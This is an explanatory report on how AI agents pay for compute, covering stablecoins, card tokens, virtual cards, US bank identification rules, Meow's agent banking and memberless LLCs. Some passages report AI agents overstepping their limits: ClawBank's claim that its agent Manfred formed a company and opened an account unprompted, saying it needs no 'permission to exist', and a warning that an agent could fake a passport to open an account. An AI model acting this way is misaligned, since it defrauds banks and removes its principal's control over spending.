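# How AI agents pay for compute: stablecoins, bank and card payments, and identity checks for software that is not a legal person

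## What an AI agent needs in order to buy compute

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as running code or buying a service, with little human input at each step. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes the usual loop, in which the model writes out an action, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool, and the model receives the result before the next step. The agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. Much of what an agent uses costs money, and a large part of that is compute, meaning processing power sold as rented machines, as time on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) or as individual calls to a model.

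An AI agent has difficulty paying for compute because banks must establish who their customers are, and an agent has no legal name, birth date or address. It is also not a legal person, meaning a human being or organisation that can legally own property, make contracts and be sued. Since at least 2024, people in the crypto industry have argued that agents will therefore pay over blockchains. Meanwhile, payment companies, card networks and cloud providers have built products that let agents spend in other ways. People still disagree about how much of the problem is technical, how much is legal, and who should be responsible for what an agent buys.

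### The ordinary arrangement

An AI agent usually buys compute through its developer's account. The developer opens an account with a seller, accepts the terms and stores a card. The seller issues a key for its API (application programming interface, the means by which one program uses another's service). The key is a secret string that the developer puts in the agent's settings and the agent attaches to each request. The seller uses the key to identify the account, does the work and charges that account. The agent never pays in its own name. The developer is the customer and is billed for every request, including pointless ones the agent makes when it gets stuck in a loop.

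Sellers charge for compute in three main ways:

- **Monthly bill.** The seller meters use and charges the card afterwards, as the large cloud companies do. This is a form of credit, so the seller wants to know whom to pursue if the card fails.
- **Prepaid credit.** The developer pays in advance and each call draws down the balance. The seller risks less, but somebody still has to open the account that holds the balance.
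- **Price per call.** The seller quotes a price for one request and collects it on the spot. Nobody owes anything afterwards, so the seller can do without an account altogether. ForkLog gives the example of CoinGecko, a crypto data company, which sells market data to agents at $0.01 a request with no registration and no API key.

The developer's account works well as long as the developer knows in advance what the agent will need. In Stripe's conference session *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, Steve Kaliski, an engineer at the payments company, showed what happens otherwise. Partway through a task, an agent finds that historical weather data for a ZIP code would help, which nobody had foreseen. A weather company sells the data through an API, but the agent has no key, so it has to stop and ask its user to get one. The user may end up with a recurring subscription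 just to make one request, for data that cost one cent in Kaliski's demonstration.

Stripe's documentation for sellers, *Machine payments*, describes the same obstacle: creating an account, choosing a subscription and entering payment details all require human input. Zhang and colleagues add that a checkout designed for a person does not allow for agents that find services on their own and deal with unfamiliar sellers. The problem is worse for an agent meant to run for weeks without supervision, since there may be no one to ask for help.

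It is unclear how common these situations are. An agent that always calls the same two model providers does not need a new way to pay. If an agent uses many models, its principal can open one account with a reseller that passes calls on to them, which removes much of the problem of dealing with unfamiliar sellers without changing how payments are made.

### Bank and card rails, and blockchain rails

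A payment rail is the system that moves money from payer to payee. On bank and card rails, firms keep the ledgers. When a cardholder buys something online, the seller sends the card details through the card network to the bank that issued the card, the bank approves or declines, and the money reaches the seller later. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a law firm's overview by Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, contrasts this with crypto, where the payer sends the money instead of authorising the seller to collect it. Bank wires are also sent by the payer, so the contrast does not apply to all bank payments. A cardholder can dispute a charge and perhaps get the money back, but a confirmed blockchain transfer has no such procedure unless someone has built one on top.

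Payment methods also differ in how small a payment they can handle. Stripe sets a minimum of $0.50 for an agent's card payment and $0.01 for a payment in stablecoins. An agent paying by card for data priced at one cent per request would have to buy at least fifty requests at a time. Zhang and colleagues also object that card products for agents require separate authorisation for each payment, which adds overhead when a task involves many small purchases. Some sellers charge less than a cent per request. Guillaume Poncin, chief technology officer of the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, said in the Stripe session that a dollar buys thousands of Alchemy's API calls, a case most of the new payment protocols handle badly. Stripe lets such sellers count usage in fractions of a cent and settle once the total reaches a cent.

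A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and update by shared rules, with no single firm in charge. An owner controls funds on it with a pair of keys. On Ethereum and networks built on it, the private key is a random number *k* between 1 and roughly 2^256. Software multiplies a fixed point *G* on an elliptic curve by *k* to get the public key, *K = kG*. The multiplication is quick, but no publicly known method can reverse it in a practical amount of time, so the owner can publish *K* without revealing *k*. Others send money to an address, which is a shortened hash of *K*.

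To pay, the software writes a message ("move 0.01 from this address to that one") and signs it with the private key. The computers running the network check the signature against the public key, confirm that the address holds enough, and record the transfer. No step involves a name. *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI*, an article on the payments news site PYMNTS, describes a wallet as a key pair "that exists independently of human identity", and a program can generate one in well under a second. The drawback is that anyone who copies the private key can spend the money, and losing the only copy means losing the money.

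Agents mostly pay with stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Without that stability, the two cents a seller charges for a model call could lose value within hours. Agents mostly use USDC, which the American company Circle issues. Circle holds reserves against the tokens and redeems them for dollars. USDC therefore has a regulated issuer, even when nobody has identified the holder of a particular wallet.

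Whoever holds a wallet's private keys controls its payments. In a custodial wallet, a company holds the keys for the user and can refuse a payment. In a self-custodial wallet, only the user or the agent holds them. Products for agents often fall between the two. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, sells Agentic Wallets, in which the private keys stay inside Coinbase's infrastructure and the agent spends within preset limits, according to Catenaa's *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets for AI Agents* (2026).

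One obstacle is know your customer (KYC), a financial firm's duty to establish who its customer is. Governments impose it mainly to hinder money laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. A bank that knows its customer can check the name against a sanctions list, notice when payments do not fit the customer's business, and tell investigators whose account it was. Kennedy noted in *When AI agents start making payments* (2026) that the checks rely on there being a person, or at least a company, behind every transaction. An agent can hardly be sanctioned or prosecuted, so recording it as the customer would defeat the purpose of the checks.

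### Armstrong's argument

On 9 March 2026 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, wrote on X that there would soon be more AI agents than humans making transactions. "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet," he added, as Asianet Newsable reported. He had used nearly the same sentence in August 2024, when he announced that one AI had bought model output from another, according to The Defiant's *Coinbase Says it Unlocked First AI-to-AI Crypto Transaction*. He explained the point more fully on 16 October 2025, in an interview that Goldman Sachs published as *Brian Armstrong*. Basu (2026), in *Coinbase CEO Says Banking Rules Aren’t Built for AI*, quotes his reasoning that agents will use stablecoins because "they can't get a credit card or bank account opened themselves", and that financial regulation requires identification.

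Laid out as an argument, with one premise about sellers that the post leaves unstated, it goes like this:

1. Financial firms must identify their customers.
2. An agent cannot be identified as a customer.
3. A crypto wallet needs only a key.
4. Sellers of compute accept payment from wallets.
5. Therefore agents will pay for compute with crypto.

Firms have a duty to identify their customers, though its exact wording matters and differs between kinds of firm. It also seems true for now that an agent cannot be a customer, but agents ordinarily get compute without being one. A bank can take the principal as its customer and let the agent operate the account. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports on a product of roughly this sort from Ant International, a payments company. Despite the headline, the product is a business account that agents can use under set permissions.

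An agent can create a wallet without an identity check, but the wallet is empty until somebody puts money in it. Usually a person or company does this by buying USDC through an exchange that has checked their identity. The agent could instead earn USDC by selling services to other wallets, which need not involve an identity check. A stablecoin may pass through several wallets before anyone exchanges it for dollars, and PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) describes US regulators trying to decide where along that path the identity rules should apply.

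Some sellers, including CoinGecko, take wallet payments. Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo have a standard for payments by software, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP). *Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol Gives AI Agents a Way to Spend Money* counts more than 100 services in the protocol's directory at launch, including model providers and compute platforms. However, a listed model provider may not take crypto, because the protocol supports both cards and stablecoins and each seller chooses which to accept.

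Even if all the premises are true, they show only that an agent *can* pay by crypto, not that it *will*, because it may have other options. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) challenges the argument on this point, suggesting that agents may not need money of their own, only permission to spend someone else's. A company would keep its cash in one place, limit what each agent may buy and from whom, and treat cards, bank transfers and stablecoins as interchangeable ways to pay.

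Supporters have a better case when they argue from convenience. Poncin argues that most of what agents buy is digital and arrives at once, so payment should settle at once too, which crypto does well. Armstrong similarly said in July 2026 that agents cannot wait three days for a wire, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms’ AI Pivots*. But domestic wires in the United States normally arrive the same day, and the Federal Reserve's FedNow service moves money between participating banks in seconds. Crypto's advantage is more plausible for payments of a few cents and for payments across borders.

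Coinbase would gain a great deal if Armstrong were right. The company launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026, less than four weeks before his post, according to FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts*. It also developed x402, an open protocol that puts a stablecoin payment inside an ordinary web request, and it runs Base, a blockchain network on which agents make such payments. Customers held an average of $22 billion of USDC in Coinbase products in the third quarter of 2026, and the company said its share of USDC's economics over the past year was about half, according to NewsBTC's *Coinbase Reports $719M Q3 Profit as Prediction Markets and USDC Grow* (2026). *Coinbase第三季財報淨利7.19億美元 交易收入年減44%股價重挫* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reports that stablecoins brought in $307 million of Coinbase's $1.2156 billion in revenue that quarter, or about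 a quarter. Coinbase's interest doesn't make Armstrong's argument wrong, but it is a reason to check his premises independently.

### Three questions in one

Armstrong's sentence compares a legal obstacle to agents having bank accounts with their technical ability to have crypto wallets. Because these are different issues, it helps to ask three questions about each payment rail separately.

An agent can technically pay if it has a key and a funded wallet, or a card credential from its principal. Stripe's tools let an agent pass a seller a token tied to a person's card. The token works only for that seller, up to a set amount and until a set date. In Kaliski's demonstration, a $25 charge on a $25 token went through, and Stripe declined a $50 charge.

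Whether a firm may lawfully serve an AI agent depends more on the firm than on the agent. A company selling weather data does not have a bank's duty to identify its customers. A company that moves other people's money may need licences, and Klungness and colleagues argue that this depends on how much control it has over the payments. Software that only carries out payments the user has already authorised will probably count as a tool. A platform that holds or shares the wallet's keys, pools users' funds, or can pause and redirect payments may count as a money transmitter, whatever it calls itself. But the power to stop a payment also protects a principal from a faulty agent, so a platform that gives up that power to avoid regulation also gives up a safeguard.

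Klungness and colleagues list four parties who could be responsible for a mistaken or fraudulent payment: the user, the developer of the AI system, the firm that offered it to the user, and the merchant. It is not yet clear which of them is responsible under US law. Armstrong's post does not address the question. *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September 2026 where members of Congress faced it. Heath Tarbert of Circle told them that agents need programmable payment rails that run around the clock, and they pressed Circle on what identity controls would apply when software starts the transaction.

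A dispute between Amazon and Meta shows that a seller can refuse an agent that is technically able to pay. According to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026), Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it from its shop two weeks later. Amazon objected that Meta had given no notice and that Muse does not identify itself as an agent while browsing. Meta replied that the user approves every purchase. That may well be true, but Amazon cannot see the approval because it happens inside Muse, and paying in USDC would not have made it visible.

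## An AI agent and a US bank account

In the United States, Armstrong's claim that AI agents can't open bank accounts depends on a federal customer identification rule, section 1020.220 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule requires each bank to have a written customer identification program (CIP). Before opening an account, the bank must collect the customer's name, address and identification number, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. It must then check enough of this information to form a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer" (eCFR, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*).

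### The bank's checklist

| The bank needs | From a human | From a company | From an AI agent applying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Own name | Registered name | A label its developer chose |
| Date of birth | Required | Not required | None |
| Address | Home or business street address | Principal place of business, local office or other physical location | At most, the location of a server |
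| Identification number | Social Security number, or a passport or similar number for a foreigner | Employer identification number | None |
| Documents, if the bank relies on them | Driver's licence or passport | Articles of incorporation, business licence or similar | None |

The rule doesn't define what a name is, so a developer could enter "Atlas" for a piece of software. But a bank checks a person's name against a record such as a passport or a credit bureau's file, and a company's name against its articles of incorporation. No such record exists for Atlas. The developer could also rename Atlas the next day, or run forty copies of it, and the bank couldn't tell which of them was its customer.

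The date-of-birth requirement applies only to individuals. An agent that applied as an individual would have to supply a date of birth, but it has no birth certificate. If it applied as an organisation, it would instead need documents showing that the organisation exists.

A server address has a similar problem. The regulation lets "a person other than an individual" give its principal place of business, a local office or some "other physical location". A data centre might qualify as the last of these, but the applicant must first count as a person under the regulation. The address also wouldn't help an investigator much, because it would lead to a hosting company that runs software for thousands of customers, and the agent's operator could move the agent to another country within minutes.

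The identification number is the hardest requirement for an agent to meet. A US customer must give a taxpayer identification number, which is a Social Security number for most people and an employer identification number (EIN) for a company. A foreigner can instead give the number of a passport or of another government document that shows nationality or residence and has a photograph. A bank may open an account for a customer whose application for a taxpayer number is pending, but an agent has no basis for applying in its own right.

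Banks can also verify identity without documents. FFIEC's *Customer Identification Program* (2021), a chapter of the manual that federal bank examiners use, lists methods such as contacting the customer, consulting a credit bureau or public database, asking other banks for references and obtaining a financial statement. An agent could reply to an email or take a phone call, but the bank would know only that something had answered.

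An agent might get further by lying about its identity. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, warned in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that an agent could give a false name and generate a picture of a passport. A careless bank might accept these, but the rule concerns the customer's true identity, so the agent would have obtained the account by fraud and the bank would have grounds to close it if it found out.

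The regulation requires a bank to have procedures for customers it can't identify, but not to refuse them all. The procedures must cover when to refuse an account, how a customer may use an account while checks continue, when to close it if the checks fail, and when to file a suspicious activity report. The bank must collect identifying information before opening the account but can verify it within a reasonable time afterwards. The extra time doesn't help an AI agent, because it can't supply enough of the information the bank must collect first.

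Regulators could change this without a new law, because a bank's federal regulator can exempt a type of account from the CIP rule if the Treasury agrees. In October 2020 the banking agencies exempted loans used to pay for property and casualty insurance, because FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, had found that they carried a low risk of money laundering. Someone could propose a similar exemption for agents' accounts with very small balances, but they would have to explain what would stop a criminal from opening thousands of them.

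### Who counts as the customer

The CIP rule protects against anonymous customers, so its application depends on who counts as a customer. A neighbouring section, 1020.100, defines a customer first as "a person that opens a new account". eCFR's *General Provisions* defines "person" to cover individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts, estates, associations, other unincorporated groups, Indian tribes and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities".

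An AI agent is not on the list, and because it isn't a legal person, the final phrase doesn't cover it either. But who that phrase covers depends on other law. If a state gave AI agents legal personality, they might become "persons" for banking purposes without any change to FinCEN's regulations. Knobel imagines tax havens raising money by registering agents as "artificial persons" with official names and addresses. A bank would still have to verify the agent's identity, but it would have a government record to check.

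The second part of the definition of a customer looks more promising for agents. It covers an individual who opens an account for someone without legal capacity, such as a minor, or for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club", as reproduced in FindLaw's *Definitions*. The same wording appears in the 2010 edition of U.S. Treasury's *Anti-Money Laundering Programs*, in a section dating from 2003, and in the copy that CustomsMobile last checked for updates on 11 February 2026.

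A developer probably can't open an account for an agent in the way a treasurer opens one for a gardening club. An agent is certainly not a legal person, but the general definitions don't say what an "entity" is. A court would probably interpret the word in light of the civic club example, and a civic club is a group of people with money in common. In law, a program is closer to property, like the club's computer, than to such a group. There seems to be no ruling on the point.

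It may not matter much, because in these cases the customer is the individual who opens the account. The FFIEC tells examiners that the bank must obtain that individual's identifying information. The developer would supply a name, birth date, address and Social Security number, and the agent would appear, at most, in the account's title. The bank could refuse even that, because the CIP rule sets minimum requirements and doesn't oblige a bank to accept anyone. A company couldn't use the civic-club provision, which applies only to individuals, and would itself be the customer for any account it opened.

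Under the FFIEC manual, when an agent opens an account on behalf of another person, the bank must identify the person the account is for. The manual uses "agent" in the ordinary legal sense, such as a lawyer or employee acting for someone else. The result should be the same when software fills in the application, so if an AI agent applies on behalf of a company, the customer is the company.

Under the CIP rule, a bank's existing account holder doesn't count as a new customer if the bank reasonably believes it knows who the holder is. The rule would therefore let a company open a separate account for each of its agents at its current bank without going through identification again.

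### What Meow launched

Meow Technologies, a San Francisco financial technology company founded in 2021, built a product that lets an AI agent apply for a bank account on behalf of a business. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* dates the announcement to 8 April 2026, a day before Meow's own launch post. In that post, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account*, Crawford (2026) wrote that an agent could open a business checking account, issue cards, check balances, send invoices and start transfers, all from a conversation in Claude or ChatGPT. Meow is not a bank, so Cross River Bank and Grasshopper Bank provide the accounts.

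Meow publishes instructions for agents to follow, and the technical documentation in Meow's *Onboard a business entity via the API* fills in the details. For an American company that already exists, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The agent starts an application with the user's email address, and the user passes on a six-digit code.
2. The agent enters the company's name, address, tax number, industry and reasons for wanting the account.
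3. The agent adds the company's representatives, meaning its officers and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. One of them has to be the signer, with a title such as chief executive or managing member.
4. The representatives go through identity checks.
5. The agent uploads proof of incorporation and proof of the company's physical address, such as a lease or utility bill.
6. The user opens a link to accept the legal agreements, and the agent submits the application.
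7. Meow approves or rejects it. After approval, the user sets a password and a second login factor, signs in and chooses the agent's permissions.

For the identity check, Meow hands the user over to Plaid, a company that verifies identities for financial firms. Plaid collects a photograph of an identity document, a selfie, a Social Security number or foreign equivalent, and a home address (Crawford, 2026, *Founder Identity Verification*). The agent receives only a reference number, a time and a pass or fail result. Crawford writes that the rest is kept from the agent because the bank has to keep identity records in a system that it controls or contracts for, and because a language model's conversation history is a poor place to store a Social Security number.

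Crawford calls this the "single human-touch moment" in the process, but the user also has to read out the email code, accept the agreements and set up the login. The agent is also less strictly separated from the personal data than Crawford suggests. According to its documentation, Meow lets software that already holds a representative's birth date and Social Security number submit them directly, without sending the person a link. Meow checks a human's identity with either method, but an agent using the direct one would have all the personal data that the Plaid arrangement keeps from it.

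Meow also limits what the agent can do once the account is open. Under its current instructions, every transfer stays a draft until a person approves it. The agent can create cards, but each works for only one purchase, with a limit of $1,000 unless Meow has set a different one. *Why Every Bank Account Will Be Opened by an AI Agent* (Arvanaghi, 2026), a post by Meow's chief executive, compares such a card to a prepaid gift card, because a mistake can cost no more than the amount on it. Single-use cards would suit an agent that buys $50 of model credit every few days, but they would be a clumsy way to pay for thousands of one-cent requests.

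Meow's own pages differ on whether the agent can see the account number. In its launch post, Meow promised that the account and routing numbers would never reach the AI. Two months later, *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026), a walkthrough of the product, described the account number "landing in the chat". The walkthrough may be loosely worded, but a business relying on that safeguard should find out which page is right.

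The business owns the account throughout. Cross River Bank's *Business Deposit Account Agreement* is a contract between the bank and the depositor, with Meow as a service provider. Meow's *AI Agents and Business Accounts* (2026) advises that an agent should never be the legal customer, beneficial owner, officer or signer. Under Meow's *Terms of Service*, the person who registers accepts full responsibility for transactions made through their login.

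### One company for each agent

On 28 May 2026 Meow began letting agents set up a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners don't normally have to pay its debts themselves, and open the LLC's bank account in the same conversation. "Each agent gets to be a real business now," wrote Arvanaghi (2026) in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company and Open Your Business Bank*, but the business is the LLC, and the agent works for it. The quote is also hard to reconcile with Meow's advice that an agent should never be the customer or an owner.

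Owners still have reasons to want such an LLC. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, argues that the idea only became practical once forming a company took fifteen minutes. Arvanaghi argues that separate companies keep the bookkeeping clean and limit the damage if one project fails. A seller of compute might object to that limit, because if an agent runs up a large bill on credit and its LLC has $200 in the bank, the owner is protected and the seller takes the loss. Sellers can ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the owner.

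The LLC meets the bank's checklist because it has a registered name, a certificate of formation, an address and an EIN. Meow still needs a human because its formation process includes an identity check on a "responsible party", a term from tax law. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which issues EINs, requires private applicants to name a responsible party, and since 2019 this has had to be an individual.

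### Companies with no human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law already allows a company with no humans in it. In his method, someone forms an LLC as its only member and writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the LLC. The agreement requires the LLC to do whatever a particular piece of software decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members and the software in control.

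According to *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021), the technique would work for any program, however simple, and any existing person or company could use it. The software controls a legal person, which can own property and make contracts, without becoming one itself. The American Law Institute, in a notice about the book, describes the result as legal personhood "or a very close surrogate of it".

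One objection is that an LLC isn't supposed to survive without members. In many states, an LLC dissolves by default after 90 days without a member, so the technique works only if the operating agreement can override that rule. A court might also decide that no legislature meant to let software own itself in all but name, and refuse to read the statute as allowing it.

Bayern (2019) offers an alternative to the memberless company, an LLC with thousands of members who can act only by unanimous agreement. In practice they would never agree, so they would have no more power over the software than if they didn't exist. It is hard to see why the law should accept this company and reject the memberless one. Bayern adds that US states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. One permissive state could therefore be enough for software-run companies to operate in the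 others.

This seems right as an argument about who controls a company. Getting the company a bank account is harder, because of a rule about beneficial owners, meaning the humans who ultimately own or control a company. Section 1010.230 of the same regulations requires a bank to identify two sorts of people when a company opens an account:

- each individual, "if any", who owns 25% or more of the company, which can be at most four people;
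- "a single individual with significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the company, such as its chief executive or managing member.

The words "if any" apply only to owners. A memberless LLC can truthfully answer that nobody owns 25% of it, and so can an LLC with thousands of small members, but both must still name a person who can direct the company. If that person does have this power, the software is no longer in sole control, and if the person only lends a name, the company has given the bank false information. The bank might not notice, because it is allowed to rely on what the company tells it about its beneficial owners unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer.

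More plausibly, the founder could get the EIN and open the bank account while still running the LLC, then withdraw. The beneficial ownership rule applies when the account is opened, so the founder's departure wouldn't by itself trigger a new check under that rule. The IRS requires a company to report a new responsible party within 60 days, but a company with nobody left in it would have no one to name. FinCEN keeps a separate register of beneficial owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to it. A bank could still discover the change through routine monitoring and close the account.

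In May 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, claimed that its agent Manfred had formed a company in Ohio, Aineko LLC, without any direct instruction to do so, as JBizNews reported. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), Manfred filed the tax form online, received an employer identification number (EIN) within seconds and opened an insured US bank account in the LLC's name. The agent supposedly posted "I do not need permission to exist" on X, according to Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*.

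The story is consistent with everything above. Software can fill in forms, and an LLC can hold an account. If ClawBank followed the rules, the tax application named a human as responsible party and the bank identified a human with control of the company. BlockEden.xyz mentions that the application included the customer information the law requires. Manfred may still have decided to start the process, but the account would belong to a company with a human in control. The claim comes from ClawBank, which has an obvious interest in it.

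### Should every company need a human?

Knobel thinks governments should rule out companies without humans before any exist. Knobel worries that software is hard to punish, and that an agent could set up hundreds of limited-liability companies with perhaps no director or owner to pursue when one of them did harm. Knobel would require every company to have at least one human who is legally responsible if no one else is. Officials would confirm in person that this human exists when the company forms and whenever its ownership changes. Knobel would also suspend remote company formation until there is a reliable way to detect faked video.

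Checking again when ownership changes would address the case of a founder who opens an account and then leaves. It would also stop an agent from buying a "shelf company", which somebody registered earlier in order to sell. The weak point is the human who signs, who might be a stranger paid a few hundred dollars. Knobel proposes making that person liable, which would at least raise the price of a signature. The ban on remote formation seems harder to justify, because it would burden every honest founder who lives abroad, and Knobel calls the danger a "science-fiction problem".

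Bayern is much less worried, and sees software-run organisations as a useful new legal form. Part of the disagreement is about what accountability requires. An LLC without members can still be sued, and a creditor can take whatever is in its bank account, so if it leaves a bill unpaid, it may not matter whether a human is responsible for it. If it launders money or sells drugs, this matters a great deal, because seizing a small balance punishes nobody. Anti-money-laundering law is mainly about such crimes, so banks are unlikely to stop asking for a human.

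### The European Union

European banks must also identify their customers and the humans who own or control them. Under the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, adopted in 2024 and applying from July 2027, a bank that can find no beneficial owner must record this and identify the company's senior managers instead. A company with neither owners nor managers would therefore fail the European checks too. The EU is stricter when a bank can't complete its checks, because the bank must refuse the business relationship, whereas an American bank follows its own written procedures.

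Forming the company may be easier in Europe. EU law requires member states to let at least private limited companies be formed online, and Knobel notes that in Estonia this can take under two hours. The EU has also promised guidelines by 2027 on how financial firms should check customers remotely. Whether an AI agent could pass those checks will depend largely on how well they distinguish a real face and passport from generated ones.

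## Payment cards lent to an agent

An AI agent doesn't need its own bank account if someone who has one lets it spend. A payment card suits this because a bank has already identified the cardholder and most online sellers take cards. But giving the agent an ordinary card number is risky. Someone could find the number in the agent's logs, or trick the agent into typing it into a fake checkout page, and then spend up to the card's full limit. The bank would also struggle to tell the agent's purchases from the cardholder's. To address these problems, card networks give the agent a token in place of the number, and business-card companies give it a separate card with a small limit.

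### Tokens from Visa and Mastercard

A card token is a substitute number that a card network can match to the real card. Unlike a stablecoin, it has no value of its own. Phones use these tokens for contactless payments. In April 2025, Mastercard and Visa announced versions for AI agents, called Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to spend up to $50 this week on GPU time from one cloud company. Going by Visa's developer guide and the usual course of a card payment, the purchase would work roughly like this:

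1. The developer enrols a credit, debit or prepaid card in the app that runs the agent. Visa supplies a token for the card. The developer also sets up a passkey, a login credential tied to a phone or computer, which they unlock with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
2. The developer tells the app what the agent may buy and within what limits, and approves this with the passkey. The app encrypts the instruction and sends it to Visa.
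3. When the agent finds suitable GPU time, it sends Visa a signed request for payment credentials. Visa checks the signature against its registry of agents before releasing them.
4. The cloud company submits the token as it would a card number. Visa matches it to the real card, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the charge.
5. The issuing bank pays the cloud company's bank through Visa, usually within a few days, and the developer owes the issuing bank as for any other purchase.
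6. The developer or the bank can cancel the token at any time without replacing the card. Cancelling it doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

Mastercard calls its equivalents "agentic tokens". According to Eco, a stablecoin company, Mastercard checks each payment against the cardholder's rules before approving it. Its fraud software also factors in which agent is paying and how recently the cardholder gave consent. Mastercard promised issuing banks more visibility and control over these payments than they would have if an agent typed in a card number.

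A token can be more restricted than the card it stands for. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce Pushes ‘Know Your Human’ Into Verification Processes* describes tokens that work only with a particular merchant, device or sales channel. The Stripe tokens in Kaliski's demonstration are also limited by amount and time.

Such limits cap the damage from a bad purchase but don't prevent one. The bank can see that the agent spent $40 at an approved cloud company, but not that it rented the wrong kind of GPU. Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks. In each task, the model had to find out what a customer needed and buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and even the best model failed 17.8%. These rates may not carry over to compute, since buying a television for a customer with vague needs is probably harder than buying more of the same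 model calls, but they are a good reason to set a low limit.

Visa also asks who is behind the agent. Its registration form has a setting for AI agents, but the applicant must give a company's legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It must also give either a business number, such as an EIN, or details of an existing relationship with a bank that handles card payments for merchants. A small developer can go through an intermediary that connects to Visa on its behalf. An agent with no company behind it could not register, even if somebody lent it a card.

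### How much agents use them

Both systems were live by late 2026, but few people used them. Hobart-Williams (2026) reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in operation in October and expected to double that number within months. Ryan McInerney, Visa's chief executive, said that over the next four quarters agents' purchases would remain "very small" relative to Visa's business. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its last financial year but did not disclose how many involved agents. A month earlier, McInerney had said that people were adopting AI for shopping, but not yet for payment, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

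Mastercard started with Citi and US Bank cardholders and planned to include every US Mastercard by mid-November 2025, according to its *Agentic commerce momentum*. Sellers also have to be ready, and in late October 2026 merchants and payment processors were still preparing for agents' tokens, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported. Mastercard has since sought wider use through partnerships with OpenAI and the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026).

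Hobart-Williams notes that in July 2026 Mastercard cited research showing that agents made 0.4% of online purchases, or 0.2% by value. The average purchase through an agent was therefore about half the size of the average online purchase. These figures cover all online shopping, so they don't show how much compute agents buy by card. Visa expects automatic payment of invoices between businesses to be among the first uses to catch on, and companies buy compute more like that than like consumers shopping online.

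### Virtual cards for a company's agents

A virtual card is a card number without a physical card, which a business can create for one purpose and cancel afterwards. The agent sees the number but can use it only within that card's limits. The seller doesn't have to support agents' tokens, because the agent can enter the number in any ordinary card form. Virtual cards are therefore simpler for topping up an account with a model provider.

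Mercury, which provides business accounts, introduced cards for agents in August 2026. Its chief executive, Immad Akhund, said customers had already been giving agents ordinary virtual cards, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*. A business sets the budget, permitted merchants and spending categories for the new cards, and Mercury automatically declines any purchase outside those limits. The agent can buy things within them without approval for each purchase.

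Mercury doesn't let an agent spend with a card it created itself. Mercury's *Agent cards* says that only a human can create an agent card, in the web or mobile app, with a daily, weekly or monthly limit. An agent can create ordinary virtual cards through Mercury's API, but it can't read their numbers. It can read an agent card's number, but Mercury's *Vault API retrieve agent card credentials* says that it can't raise the card's limit or unfreeze it. An agent that went wrong could therefore waste the money on the cards it had, but it couldn't create another card it could spend with.

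Other products give the agent more freedom. Privacy.com, which sells virtual cards, has a connector for Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* page lists tools that let Claude create a card, read its number, unpause it and change its spending limit. A spending limit offers little protection if the agent can change it without a person's approval. Agents can also create Meow's cards, but the customer sets the controls, according to Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026).

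Companies can also use Stripe to build their own card products for agents. *Issuing for agents* gives the example of a travel agent whose card works only at airlines and hotels. The business can tighten or loosen the controls at any time. Limits by category of seller are imprecise for compute, because a category that covers a chosen cloud company will also cover many of its competitors. Stripe also offers a wallet for agents, in which the agent first submits a spending request with an amount and a description of the purchase. If the seller has an ordinary card form, the agent must also name the seller, and it receives a card number that works once, according to *Enable agents to spend*.

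### The fixed fee

Cards have a more basic problem with very small payments, which is that sellers often pay a fixed fee for each one. Stripe's standard US price for an online card payment was 2.9% plus 30 cents on 3 November 2026, according to Checkout Page's *Stripe fees in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that builds checkout pages for Stripe users. On a charge of *x* dollars, the fee is 0.30 + 0.029*x*. As a share of the charge, that is

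0.029 + 0.30/*x*.

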